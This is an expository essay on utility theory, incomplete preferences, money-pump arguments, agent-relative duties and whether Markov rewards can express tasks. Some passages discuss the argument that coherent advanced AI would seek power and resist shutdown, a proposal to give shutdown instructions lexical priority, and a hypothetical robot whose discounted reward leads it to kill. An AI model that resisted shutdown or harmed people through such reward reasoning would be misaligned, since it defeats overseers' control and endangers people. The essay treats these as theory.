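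When there are infinitely many options, it may be impossible to write a ranking as numbers. Suppose virtue has lexical priority over pleasure, and a life can have any amount of each between 0 and 1. At every level of virtue, a life with full pleasure must get a higher number than a life with none, so at least one fraction lies between the two numbers. The numbers for a higher level of virtue must all be above those for a lower level, so no two levels can share a fraction. But there are more levels of virtue between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no utility function can represent this ranking.

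Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that when the options are amounts of several goods, a ranking can be written as a number if it is *continuous*. A ranking is continuous if, whenever X is better than Y, anything close enough to X is also better than anything close enough to Y. Lexical priority violates this condition because even the smallest loss of virtue can outweigh any advantage in pleasure.

### Lotteries and the size of differences

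Debreu's numbers record only the order of the options. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the differences between the numbers a meaning as well, by considering how people rank lotteries. If *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z is a lottery with a chance *p* of X and otherwise Z, their conditions, as Thornley (2023) states them in *There are no coherence theorems*, come to this:

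| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X | There are no gaps |
| Transitivity | If X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z | The ranking carries over from step to step |
| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ *p*Y + (1 − *p*)Z | Adding the same chance of a third thing to both sides keeps their order |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then *p*X + (1 − *p*)Z ≻ Y ≻ *q*X + (1 − *q*)Z for some *p* and *q* | A good enough chance of the best beats the middle option, and a poor enough chance loses to it |

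Here *p* and *q* lie strictly between 0 and 1. A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents it by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$X \succsim Y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o)$$

To find Ben's utilities, we can set tuna at 1 and anchovies at 0. We then offer him a choice between bread for certain and a ticket that gives him tuna with probability *p* and anchovies otherwise. He takes the ticket if *p* is close to 1 and the bread if *p* is close to 0. Suppose he is indifferent when *p* is 0.6. The ticket's expected utility is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the utility of bread is also 0.6.

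We can use that number to predict how Ben will rank lotteries we have not asked him about. A ticket with an even chance of bread or anchovies has an expected utility of 0.3. If he satisfies the axioms, he must be indifferent between that ticket and one that gives tuna with probability 0.3 and anchovies otherwise.

We chose the 0 and the 1 ourselves, so the 0.6 does not mean that bread is 60% as good as tuna or that anchovies are worthless. If we give anchovies 10 and tuna 60 instead, bread gets 40, and the new numbers represent the same ranking. The step from anchovies to bread is still 60% of the step from anchovies to tuna, and only such ratios of differences have a meaning. We can't tell from the numbers whether Ben likes tuna more than Alice does, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit. The numbers also combine how much Ben likes bread with how he feels about risk. Someone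 who enjoys all three foods as much as Ben but hates gambling might want a 0.8 chance of tuna before giving up the bread.

### Priorities need a list of numbers

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death to get the second bar. These preferences violate continuity. If two bars have a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, then one bar must have a utility that is below 1 but higher than every other number below 1, and no such number exists.

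In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed what remains when we give up continuity and keep the other conditions. Each option gets a list of utilities instead of a single one, and we compare two lists by their first entries, looking at later entries only to break ties. For the candy bars, the first entry could stand for survival and the second for candy:

- two bars: (1, 2)
- one bar: (1, 1)
- death: (0, 0)

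A gamble on two bars with a one-in-a-billion risk of death has a first entry of 0.999999999. One bar for certain has a first entry of 1, so it is better. Rankings like this are *non-Archimedean*, meaning that no number of gains lower down the list can equal a gain at the top.

Few people follow such a list, since anyone who crosses a road to buy better sweets accepts some risk of death for them. Gustafsson objects that people who did follow one would pay the same fixed sum to remove a risk of one in a billion, one in a trillion, or any smaller risk. Somebody could therefore collect that sum and give them almost nothing in return. Gustafsson calls this only "almost" an exploitation argument, because they do get something. He concedes that the argument loses its force if it can be rational to prefer one thing to another by an infinite amount.

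Some designers want such a list. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose that an instruction to shut down should have lexical priority over a machine's other tasks, so that no amount of success at a task could make it acceptable to evade the instruction.

### Gaps need several utility functions

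Alice ranks a law job paying 81,000 (A) above one paying 80,000 (A-minus). She doesn't rank either law job above, below or equal to music (B).

*Why Not Subagents?*, a LessWrong post, uses pizza toppings to show why no single utility function fits such a pattern. In Alice's case, if a lack of preference means equal utility, A and B must have the same utility, and so must B and A-minus. A and A-minus would then have equal utilities, although Alice prefers A. If we instead give A and B different utilities, we rank two careers that she does not rank.

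Two utility functions together can represent her preferences:

| Option | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (law at 81,000) | 8 | 2 |
| A-minus (law at 80,000) | 7 | 1 |
| B (music) | 3 | 7 |

In a *multi-utility representation*, one option ranks at least as high as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high a value. Both functions give A a higher value than A-minus, but one puts B above both options and the other puts it below them, so B is unranked against A and A-minus.

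Robert Aumann began the study of utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can still give a better option a higher utility every time. But a higher utility no longer implies a better option. For example, adding each option's two scores gives A 10, A-minus 8 and B 10. If we count the first score twice, the totals are 18, 15 and 13, and if we count the second twice, they are 12, 9 and 17. All three sums correctly put A above A-minus, but B ties for first place in the first sum, comes last in the second and comes first in the third. A machine that used any of these sums would introduce a comparison that Alice never made.

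Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok gave the full representation in 2004. They kept transitivity and independence, strengthened continuity somewhat, and showed that a set of utility functions can then represent the ranking of lotteries exactly. One lottery ranks at least as high as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The ranking has a gap between two lotteries when some functions favor one and some favor the other.

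The scores in the table carry even less information than ordinary utilities. We could multiply the whole first column by 10 without changing any of Alice's preferences, so comparing A's 8 in one column with B's 7 in the other is meaningless. The two columns also don't show that she has two basic values. If both functions rank one option at least as high as another, so does any weighted average of them, so we could add a hundred such averages without changing the ranking.

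Why the functions disagree is also a separate question. *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to a book on economics, describes people as "of several minds" about a trade-off when goods do not provide amounts of one common benefit, and each function could represent one of those minds. The functions could also be Rabinowicz's permissible preferences, or Broome's acceptable ways of making "better" precise.

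When a ranking has gaps, the method of finding utilities from lotteries gives a range of utilities for an option. Suppose one of Ben's utility functions puts bread at 0.5 and another puts it at 0.7, with tuna still at 1 and anchovies at 0. He prefers the bread to a ticket if the ticket's chance of tuna is 0.5 or less, and prefers the ticket if the chance is 0.7 or more. If the chance is between 0.5 and 0.7, he ranks neither above the other. Aumann had a similar example in which someone compares a cup of cocoa with a lottery between coffee and tea.

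### Telling a gap from a tie

One could object that Alice has to choose something, and that if she sometimes picks law and sometimes music, we could call her indifferent and keep a single utility function.

Thornley answers with a test like Raz's. A slight improvement to either option breaks a tie but may not close a gap. For example, someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference when a dollar comes with the egg. Gustafsson adds that without such a test the difference would have no practical importance, since relabelling every tie as a gap would not change how the person acts.

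van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which slight changes like these reveal a gap. They find that the arguments need not show any problem for rational choice, and arguably show one only if the ranking is complete. This makes sense in Alice's case. If her ranking had no gaps, she would have to be indifferent between music and each of the legal jobs while preferring one legal job to the other, so her indifference would not be transitive.

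Gustafsson argues that completeness doesn't require a mind to store an opinion about every pair of options, because a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Similarly, a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. So Alice's ranking doesn't have a gap just because she has never thought about two careers. It has one only if, after comparing them, she would neither rank one above the other nor rank them equally.

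### A circle that costs money

None of this shows that anyone *ought* to satisfy the axioms. The best-known attempt to show this is the *money-pump argument*. A money pump is a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free, even though she knew the offers in advance.

Gustafsson introduces the idea with a candidate for a professorship in 1955, who must choose between three contracts:

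- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
- assistant professor at $6,000

The candidate prefers full professor to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth $500 in lost pay to him. But he prefers assistant to full, because the difference in pay between those two is too large to ignore. The dean gives him the full professorship, then lets him pay $20 to exchange it for the assistant professorship, another $20 to exchange that for the associate professorship, and another $20 to get the full professorship back. He ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less.

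This version has a flaw. A candidate who knew all the offers in advance could see where they led and stop. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, therefore designed a pump for people who plan ahead. In a version for the professor, the dean makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
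2. Exchange it for the associate professorship.
3. Exchange it for the assistant professorship.

The candidate reasons backwards. He would accept the third offer, because he prefers assistant to full. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, so he would accept that one too. The first offer is then a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship. If he prefers full to associate by more than $20, he pays, although he could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing every offer.

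Critics of earlier pumps objected that this kind of reasoning requires a person to trust his own rationality even after acting irrationally. The new version avoids this objection because the recommended choice comes first and ends the series.

Before we conclude that someone's preferences are circular, we have to decide which outcomes count as the same. In an example from Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But if his only choice is between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences are not circular if staying at home as a coward counts as a different outcome from merely staying at home.

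If we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, we could remove any circle in this way, and the axioms would rule out nothing. Gustafsson avoids this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That seems right, but it means that the axioms are not purely formal, because we have to decide whether it is rational to care about cowardice before we can test whether the man's choices satisfy them.

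### Exchanging A for B, and B for A-minus

Someone whose ranking has gaps can also lose out through a series of exchanges. On Monday, Alice gave up law at 81,000 (A) for music (B), and on Tuesday she gave up music for law at 80,000 (A-minus).

Unlike the professor, she could have avoided the loss without acting against any preference, by keeping the legal job on Monday or the musical career on Tuesday. Gustafsson admits this would be a poor way to exploit her, because she might stop after the first exchange, and the other party would simply have traded music for law. He still thinks a rational person would never make both exchanges, so one of them must be a mistake.

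Gustafsson argues that it must be Monday's. By Tuesday, law at 81,000 is no longer available, so her having had it is a sunk cost. She has to choose between music and law at 80,000 and prefers neither. On Monday, however, she could have seen that giving up law at 81,000 might leave her with something worse and could not leave her with anything better. He concludes that she should have kept it as a precaution.

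This precaution protects her from the simple series of exchanges. But Gustafsson has a second series in which it leads her into a loss. Alice starts with law at 81,000 again, and accepting any offer ends the series:

| Offer | What she can exchange her job for | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law at 80,000 | (7, 1) |
| 2 | Law at 79,000 | (6, 0) |
| 3 | Music | (3, 7) |
| 4 | Music at slightly lower pay | (2, 6) |

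If she refuses all four offers, she keeps law at 81,000, with scores of (8, 2).

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, because she doesn't rank the lower-paid musical career against law at 81,000. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with that lower-paid career, which is worse than music, and couldn't get her anything better than music. Following the precaution, she would accept music. The second offer is then a choice between law at 79,000 and music, and she might choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she might end up with law at 79,000, which is worse than law at 80,000, and she can't expect anything better than law at 80,000. So she accepts law at 80,000, although she could have kept 81,000 by refusing every offer.

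Gustafsson blames the gaps in Alice's preferences and concludes that rational preferences must be complete. But the mistake may instead be her precaution. It is strange for her to give up 1,000 a year to protect herself from a choice that she alone will make, when she could just choose well.

### Remembering what one passed up

In reply, Thornley suggests that she can do that by following a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up law at 81,000 for music, she would refuse law at 80,000. She isn't acting against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer law at 80,000 to music.

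The policy also protects her from the series of four offers. If she has refused music, she won't take the lower-paid musical career, and if she has refused law at 80,000, she won't take law at 79,000. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to law at 81,000 or to music, and she has no reason to pay for protection.

Thornley argues that the policy can never force her to choose something she likes less, provided that she knows which offers are coming, plans ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she passes up X to choose between Y and Z. The policy would force her to act against a preference if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left only Z, which she likes less than Y. In that case, Y and Z would both be worse than X, so with foresight she would never have passed up X.

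Remembering is better than the simpler rule of exchanging what one has only for something better. That rule would also have kept Alice from ending up with law at 80,000, but it can make her miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose she starts with law at 80,000 and can get law at 81,000 only by first switching to music. She would refuse the switch because music isn't better than what she has.

Petersen covers both kinds of failure in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain. To meet the stricter standard, he proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers whole plans instead of single exchanges, and chooses among those acceptable at the time. In this example, it would see from the start that one plan leads to law at 81,000.

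The stricter standard makes sense only for a finite series of offers. Gustafsson imagines an endless series in which each offer adds more money, but a person who accepts them all has to give everything back and pay a penalty. Anyone who stops could have had more by accepting another offer, so even someone with an ordinary preference for money must forgo a sure gain.

Gustafsson's main objection to policies like Thornley's is that they give weight to options that no longer exist. He discusses a similar approach, on which people keep to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and sees nothing irrational about abandoning a plan one has no preference for keeping. That is a fair point about what reason requires when the later choice is made. But Thornley is asking whether a capable machine would have complete preferences. For his purposes, it is enough that a machine *could* follow the policy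 and would avoid losses by doing so, even if reason didn't require it to.

Another objection is that the policy gradually fills in the gaps. Once Alice has passed up law at 81,000 for music, she acts as if she ranked music above law at 80,000. The more options she turns down, the more her behaviour resembles that of someone with a complete ranking. Writers on AI call this *trammelling*. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that choosing a whole plan at the outset does not prevent trammelling but only moves all of it to the first step.

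This objection is right about any single series of choices. If Alice exchanges law at 81,000 for music and then refuses law at 80,000, an observer could explain everything she did with a complete ranking in which music comes first. But the gap in her ranking still affects which plans are open to her at the beginning. She might choose either music or law, whether the legal job pays 80,000 or 81,000. If she had been indifferent between music and law at 80,000, she would choose law at 81,000.

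### Which conclusions survive

The dispute matters for machines because of an argument that Thornley finds throughout the literature on AI safety. The argument is that "coherence theorems" show that any agent will pursue strategies that are worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Advanced machines would avoid such strategies, so they would maximise expected utility, and would tend to seek power and resist being shut down.

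Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns which rankings have an expected-utility representation, not losing strategies. The Complete Class Theorem, which people also cite, does concern losing strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments come closer, but they aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions could be false.

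He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail too if the argument for completeness fails. This is true of the versions of those axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs, but Gustafsson also defends some weaker conditions without assuming completeness. One is that strict preferences must not form a circle, as the professor's did. Another is a weaker form of independence, on which someone who prefers X to Y must not prefer Y to X when both come with the same chance of a third thing.

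Suppose Ben prefers tuna to bread, but prefers a ticket with an even chance of bread or nothing to a ticket with an even chance of tuna or nothing. He holds the bread ticket, and someone offers to exchange it for an identical one for a penny. If he refuses and wins bread, he will be able to exchange the bread for tuna. He knows he would, so keeping his ticket amounts to holding the tuna ticket. He prefers the bread ticket to that even after paying a penny, so he pays. He could have kept his original bread ticket for free by refusing both exchanges.

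So even if rationality doesn't require completeness, there is still a case against some kinds of ranking. A multi-utility representation meets both of the weaker conditions, since the ranking its functions agree on can't contain a cycle, and adding the same chance of a third option to both sides of a comparison never reverses that ranking.

### Choosing between gambles

The two bets in Caspar Hare's puzzle, from his article "Take the Sugar" (2010), show what else such a representation implies. Suppose the bonus adds 1 to each of Alice's scores, and "law" means the job at 80,000:

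| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| With bonus | Law plus bonus (8, 2) | Music plus bonus (4, 8) | (6, 5) |
| Without bonus | Music (3, 7) | Law (7, 1) | (5, 4) |

Both utility functions favour the bet with the bonus, so that bet is better, even though the two bets' results are unranked relative to each other whether the coin lands heads or tails.

In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson discuss two principles that conflict here. *Stochastic Dominance* requires us to prefer one gamble to another if it gives the same chances of outcomes we prefer. The bet with the bonus gives Alice the same even chances of law and music, but with a bonus added to each, so she must prefer it. *Statewise Maximality* permits us not to prefer one gamble to another if we are certain not to prefer its outcome to the other's. However the coin lands,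 Alice does not prefer what the bet with the bonus gives her to what the other bet would have given her, so she need not prefer the bet with the bonus. If gaps are permissible, at least one of the principles is false.

Independence counts against Statewise Maximality. Alice prefers law with the bonus to law without it, so by independence she must prefer an even chance of law with the bonus or music to an even chance of law without the bonus or music. The same reasoning applies to the bonus for music, so by transitivity she must prefer the bet with both bonuses to the bet with neither. This argument assumes that a lottery is only a list of outcomes and their chances, so it doesn't matter that law comes with heads in one bet and with tails in the other. Anyone who thinks Alice may be neutral between the bets has to explain why it matters which side of the coin goes with which career.

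Hare also considers a rule for choosing when a ranking has gaps. It permits an option if the gaps can be filled in some coherent way that leaves no alternative with a higher expected utility. This is stricter than Sen's rule, which requires only that no alternative be better.

Suppose Alice could also become an entertainment lawyer, with scores of (5, 4). Law at 81,000 scores (8, 2) and music scores (3, 7). Neither is better than this compromise on both scores, so Sen's rule permits it. But no weighting of the two scores puts it first. Law at 81,000 has a higher total if the first score has more than 40% of the weight, and music does if the first score has less than 60%.

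If Alice can also toss a coin between law at 81,000 and music, Sen's rule excludes the compromise as well, because the toss has expected utilities of (5.5, 4.5) and beats the compromise on both scores. Many people would rather take the compromise than leave their career to chance. If Alice is one of them, either these scores are wrong for her or her ranking of lotteries violates independence.

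## Can duties be expressed as a ranking of outcomes?

A ranking of outcomes would be enough to guide Alice if she only had to bring about the best outcome she could. But people also believe they have duties, such as not killing an innocent person, and these sometimes seem to forbid the act with the best outcome. If we could express duties as a ranking of outcomes, a machine with the right ranking would need no separate list of rules.

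### Which comes first, "good" or "ought"?

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Schroeder contrasts two ways of connecting what is good with what we ought to do. *Teleological* theories explain what we ought to do in terms of what is good. Examples are classical consequentialism and egoism, which holds that each person ought to do whatever is best for herself. *Fitting-attitude* theories do the reverse and explain what is good in terms of "ought". In a simple version from Henry Sidgwick, the good is what ought to be desired.

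A philosopher could combine the two by explaining what is good in terms of what we ought to *desire*, and what we ought to *do* in terms of what is good. But the explanation would be circular if "ought" meant the same thing in both places.

Consequentialists sometimes argue that we should obviously do the best action, and that actions are good only for what they lead to. Schroeder replies that their opponents can accept the first claim. "Best" is attributive in "the best action", as it is in "the best can opener". It means best as actions go, so the best action available could be one that doesn't have the best results.

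Sidgwick's formula leaves open who ought to have the desire. If "better" is more basic than "good", the formula should be about preference, so that one outcome is better than another if people ought to prefer it. T. M. Scanlon appeals to reasons instead of "ought". On his *buck-passing* account, to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that give us reasons to respond to it in certain ways. But reasons to dread something suggest that it is bad, so Scanlon has to specify which responses count. He also has to consider how strong the reasons are, because we might have some reason to want a thing and much stronger reasons not to.

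These theories are attractive partly because they can treat several uses of "good" alike. One can opener is better than another if we have stronger reasons to choose it when we need a can opener. Something is better for Alice if we have stronger reasons to choose it on her behalf.

Threats from demons are a problem here, as they were for definitions of intrinsic value. If a demon will kill your family unless you desire a stranger's suffering, it seems that you ought to desire it, but the suffering is still bad. Philosophers call this the *wrong kind of reason* problem, because the threat is a reason to have the desire but doesn't affect whether what you desire is good.

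Some philosophers have tried to separate the two kinds of reason by what they are about. The fact that suffering hurts is about the object of the desire, while the demon's threat is about the state of desiring it. Schroeder doubts that this distinction is general enough, because the same problem arises where no mental state is involved. If the demon threatens to harm your family unless you cheat at chess, you probably ought to cheat, but cheating still isn't a correct move.

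### Murdering to prevent murders

Suppose you can save two people from dying only by murdering a third. If all deaths are equally bad, two deaths are worse than one, so a simple utilitarian must say you should murder. A consequentialist can avoid this by counting murder itself as bad. If an ordinary death counts as −1 and a murder as −3, the murder is worse than the two deaths it would prevent.

Now suppose you can prevent two murders by committing one. Most people think you still shouldn't murder, although they might allow it to prevent thousands of murders. But the two murders count −6 and yours counts −3, so the ranking seems to favour murdering. A larger penalty doesn't help, because two murders are still twice as bad as one. Philosophers call this kind of duty an *agent-centred constraint*, because your own murders must count more than other people's in deciding what you should do.

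One solution is to give each person a separate ranking. *Agent-relative value* is goodness relative to a particular agent, so two people can rank the same outcomes differently without either of them being mistaken. Schroeder uses the example of Franz and Jens. Suppose that, relative to each man, his own murders count −100 and anyone else's count −1:

| Outcome | Relative to Franz | Relative to Jens |
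|---|---|---|
| Franz murders one person | −100 | −1 |
| Jens murders two people | −2 | −200 |

Franz should therefore not murder one person to prevent Jens from murdering two, though he should if it would prevent thousands of murders. The theory still resembles consequentialism, because it holds that everyone ought to do what has the best results relative to himself.

But suppose Franz knows that he will murder two people next year unless he murders someone today. All these murders would be his own, so the two next year count −200 in total and the one today counts −100. The theory implies that he should murder today, and most people would disagree. To avoid this implication, we have to make value relative to times as well as agents, so that relative to Franz today, a murder today is much worse than one next year.

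Philosophers disagree about whether agent-relative value exists. Some think the English word "good" already refers to it, which would mean that consequentialists who tell everyone to produce the best results have been recommending the agent-relative theory. Schroeder objects that "good" fails the ordinary tests for words whose meaning depends on context. Fitting-attitude theorists argue for agent-relative value differently. They hold that the good is what ought to be desired, so what everyone ought to desire is good in a neutral sense, and what Franz in particular ought to desire is good relative to Franz.

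### One ranking for everybody

Graham Oddie and Peter Milne proved in 1991 that, under fairly minimal assumptions, some agent-neutral ranking of outcomes (one that is the same for everyone) always gives the right answers about what people ought to do. This is surprising, because duties can seem to require different rankings for different people. Suppose Franz ought not to murder someone even if Jens will commit the murder otherwise, and Jens ought not to do it even if Franz will otherwise. The first duty seems to require ranking a murder by Jens as better than a murder by Franz, and the second seems to require the reverse.

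We can fit both duties into one ranking if each outcome includes who had to decide. There are then four outcomes instead of two:

- Franz decides, and murders.
- Franz decides, and leaves it to Jens, who murders.
- Jens decides, and murders.
- Jens decides, and leaves it to Franz, who murders.

A single ranking can place the second outcome above the first and the fourth above the third. But it would be strange if a murder by Jens were better or worse than a murder by Franz depending on which of them had to decide. Nobody would rank the outcomes this way without already knowing what the two men ought to do. Dividing outcomes finely enough can remove any cycle from a person's preferences, as we saw earlier, and it also lets a ranking express any duty.

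Schroeder points out that Oddie and Milne's proof doesn't show that their ranking is plausible in its own right. He also reports Shyam Nair's 2014 argument that the ranking can't be an independently plausible account of which outcomes are better. If Nair is right, a neutral ranking can still represent our duties, but a teleologist can't use it to explain them.

### Promoting and honouring

Philip Pettit distinguishes values that we should promote from values that call for some other response, which philosophers often call *honouring*. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much of it as possible, so she would tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who honours honesty tells the truth herself.

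Classical consequentialists think we should promote every value. But a person can believe that our duties come from what is valuable without accepting this. Some natural law theories, for example, hold that there are several basic values, each calling for its own kind of respect, and that we ought always to act with that respect.

This gives a more direct explanation of the constraint against murder. Franz shouldn't murder because murder is incompatible with respect for life, whatever Jens is going to do. But this makes it harder to explain why he might be allowed to murder to prevent thousands of murders. If the number of murders prevented matters at some point, a theory of honouring needs to explain when and why.

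### Can a reward function express every task?

Researchers in reinforcement learning ask a similar question about reward functions. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is roughly that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. Rewards are usually *Markov*, meaning that they depend only on the current step.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task that a designer has in mind from the reward function she uses to convey it. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. They consider three kinds of task:

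- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every other policy is unacceptable.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** The designer might consider some policies great, some good and some bad.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories**, which are sequences of states and actions. The designer might want a robot to reach its goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a subgoal within twenty.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. It expresses an ordering if the returns match that order. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes cases that no Markov reward function can express.

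In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but it doesn't matter which. In another, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. We can turn the second example into a duty to be fair. Suppose a household robot gives out one treat in the morning and one in the afternoon, and Ann and Bea should each get one. The robot's state includes only the time of day. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for giving Ann or Bea the morning treat, and *c* and *d* the rewards for giving Ann or Bea the afternoon treat, after any discounting:

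| Morning treat | Afternoon treat | Return | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bea | *a* + *d* | Yes |
| Bea | Ann | *b* + *c* | Yes |
| Ann | Ann | *a* + *c* | No |
| Bea | Bea | *b* + *d* | No |

The returns of the two fair policies add up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so do the returns of the two unfair ones. The fair policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unfair ones. Any rewards that make both fair policies optimal make the unfair policies optimal too.

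This problem comes from giving each step its own score. The same happens when matching wine to food, where no separate scores for the wine and the food could represent the diner's preferences. A ranking of whole days could represent fairness by placing the days on which each child gets a treat above the other days.

Other tasks can't be expressed by a reward function because they depend on what the agent would do in states it never reaches. Suppose a designer wants a robot that stays out of the medicine cupboard and would leave the medicines alone if it went in. Another robot also stays out but would take the medicines if it went in. Both robots receive the same rewards, so no reward function can favour the first. A ranking of outcomes can't distinguish them either, if outcomes include only what actually happens.

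Abel and colleagues also tested how common such failures are. For each setting, they generated 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies may not resemble the tasks people care about, so we can't infer from these results how often a reward function would fail to express a real duty.

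For any finite environment, their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward function or shows that there is none. However, they prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where her robot will operate may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function, even if she knows exactly what she wants the robot to do.

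### Writing the answer into the reward

A designer can always make a particular policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, describes a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The designer has to know the right action in every state before she can write this reward function, just as she would have to know everybody's duties before she could construct a neutral ranking that fits them.

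In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions can mean the same thing if they order behaviour the same way. If this is right, a reward function is a way of writing down a preference, and we need some other reason to think the preference is correct.

A designer can easily make rewards agent-relative by penalising a robot only for its own killings. But this doesn't solve the problem about times. Suppose the penalty for each killing is 100, the discount factor is 0.9 a day, and the robot predicts that it will malfunction and kill two people tomorrow unless it kills one person today. The discounted penalty for tomorrow's killings would be 180 and the penalty for today's would be 100, so the robot kills someone today. The designer could add a larger penalty for killing in exactly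 this situation, but she would again be writing the answer into the reward.

### The conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between lotteries over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it leads to are always at least as good as the other's.

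The four axioms of expected utility guarantee that each history has a utility, but not that this utility is a sum of rewards for single steps. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*. If *t*·A is the history that begins with step *t* and continues with A, the axiom amounts to

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where γ(*t*) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on *t*. Adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them or remove it, but can't reverse their order. The five axioms hold if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* such that

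$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

Our treat-giving robot violates the fifth axiom. Giving Bea the afternoon treat is better than giving it to Ann if Ann got the morning treat, but worse if Bea did, so no single ranking of the two possible afternoons holds in both cases. The medicine cupboard example conflicts with an assumption that Bowling and colleagues make before they introduce the axioms, that two policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories.

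Their theorem doesn't show whether the reward hypothesis is true, since people may disagree about whether goals have to satisfy the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that completeness rules out goals with gaps in their rankings, such as a goal that doesn't rank happiness against justice. But we can sometimes rank things that have no common unit, as Chang's example of the car and the donation showed, so they overstate the point when they add that completeness also rules out incommensurable values.

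Some constraints violate independence. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible, provided that its expected safety score isn't negative:

| Plan | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |

Plan A is better than plan B, because B breaks the safety rule. But an even chance of B or C has an expected safety score of 0, so it meets the rule. Its expected speed is 2.5, which is also higher than the 0.5 expected from an even chance of A or C. So adding the same chance of C to both plans reverses their order. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints of this kind don't always fit their axioms.

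One could reply that the example shows a flaw in the rule. The rule lets the taxi offset a chance of dangerous driving with a chance of extra caution, which is not how most people understand a duty not to endanger others.

### Adding history to the state

The obvious way to deal with rewards that depend on the past is to include the past in the state. If the robot's state in the afternoon includes who got the morning treat, we can give it a reward of 1 for choosing the other child and 0 otherwise. Bowling and colleagues show that a similar solution works for any preferences that satisfy the four expected-utility axioms. The reward for a step *t* after a history *h* is the amount of utility that the step adds:

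$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

So memory solves the fairness problem. It doesn't help with gaps or the taxi's safety rule, because these violate the other axioms. It also doesn't help with the medicine cupboard, because both robots have the same history.

Remembering everything also makes learning harder. If a robot can be in any of 10 states and take any of 4 actions, there are 40 possible combinations at each step and 40¹⁰ possible histories after ten steps, or about ten thousand trillion. If the robot treated each history as a separate state, it would almost never return to a state where it had already learned what to do.

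Many tasks require much less memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a reward for serving food only if one's hands were washed earlier and are still clean. The only extra fact the state needs to include is whether the hands are clean. A designer may not know in advance which parts of the past matter, so the paper describes algorithms that learn which facts to add.

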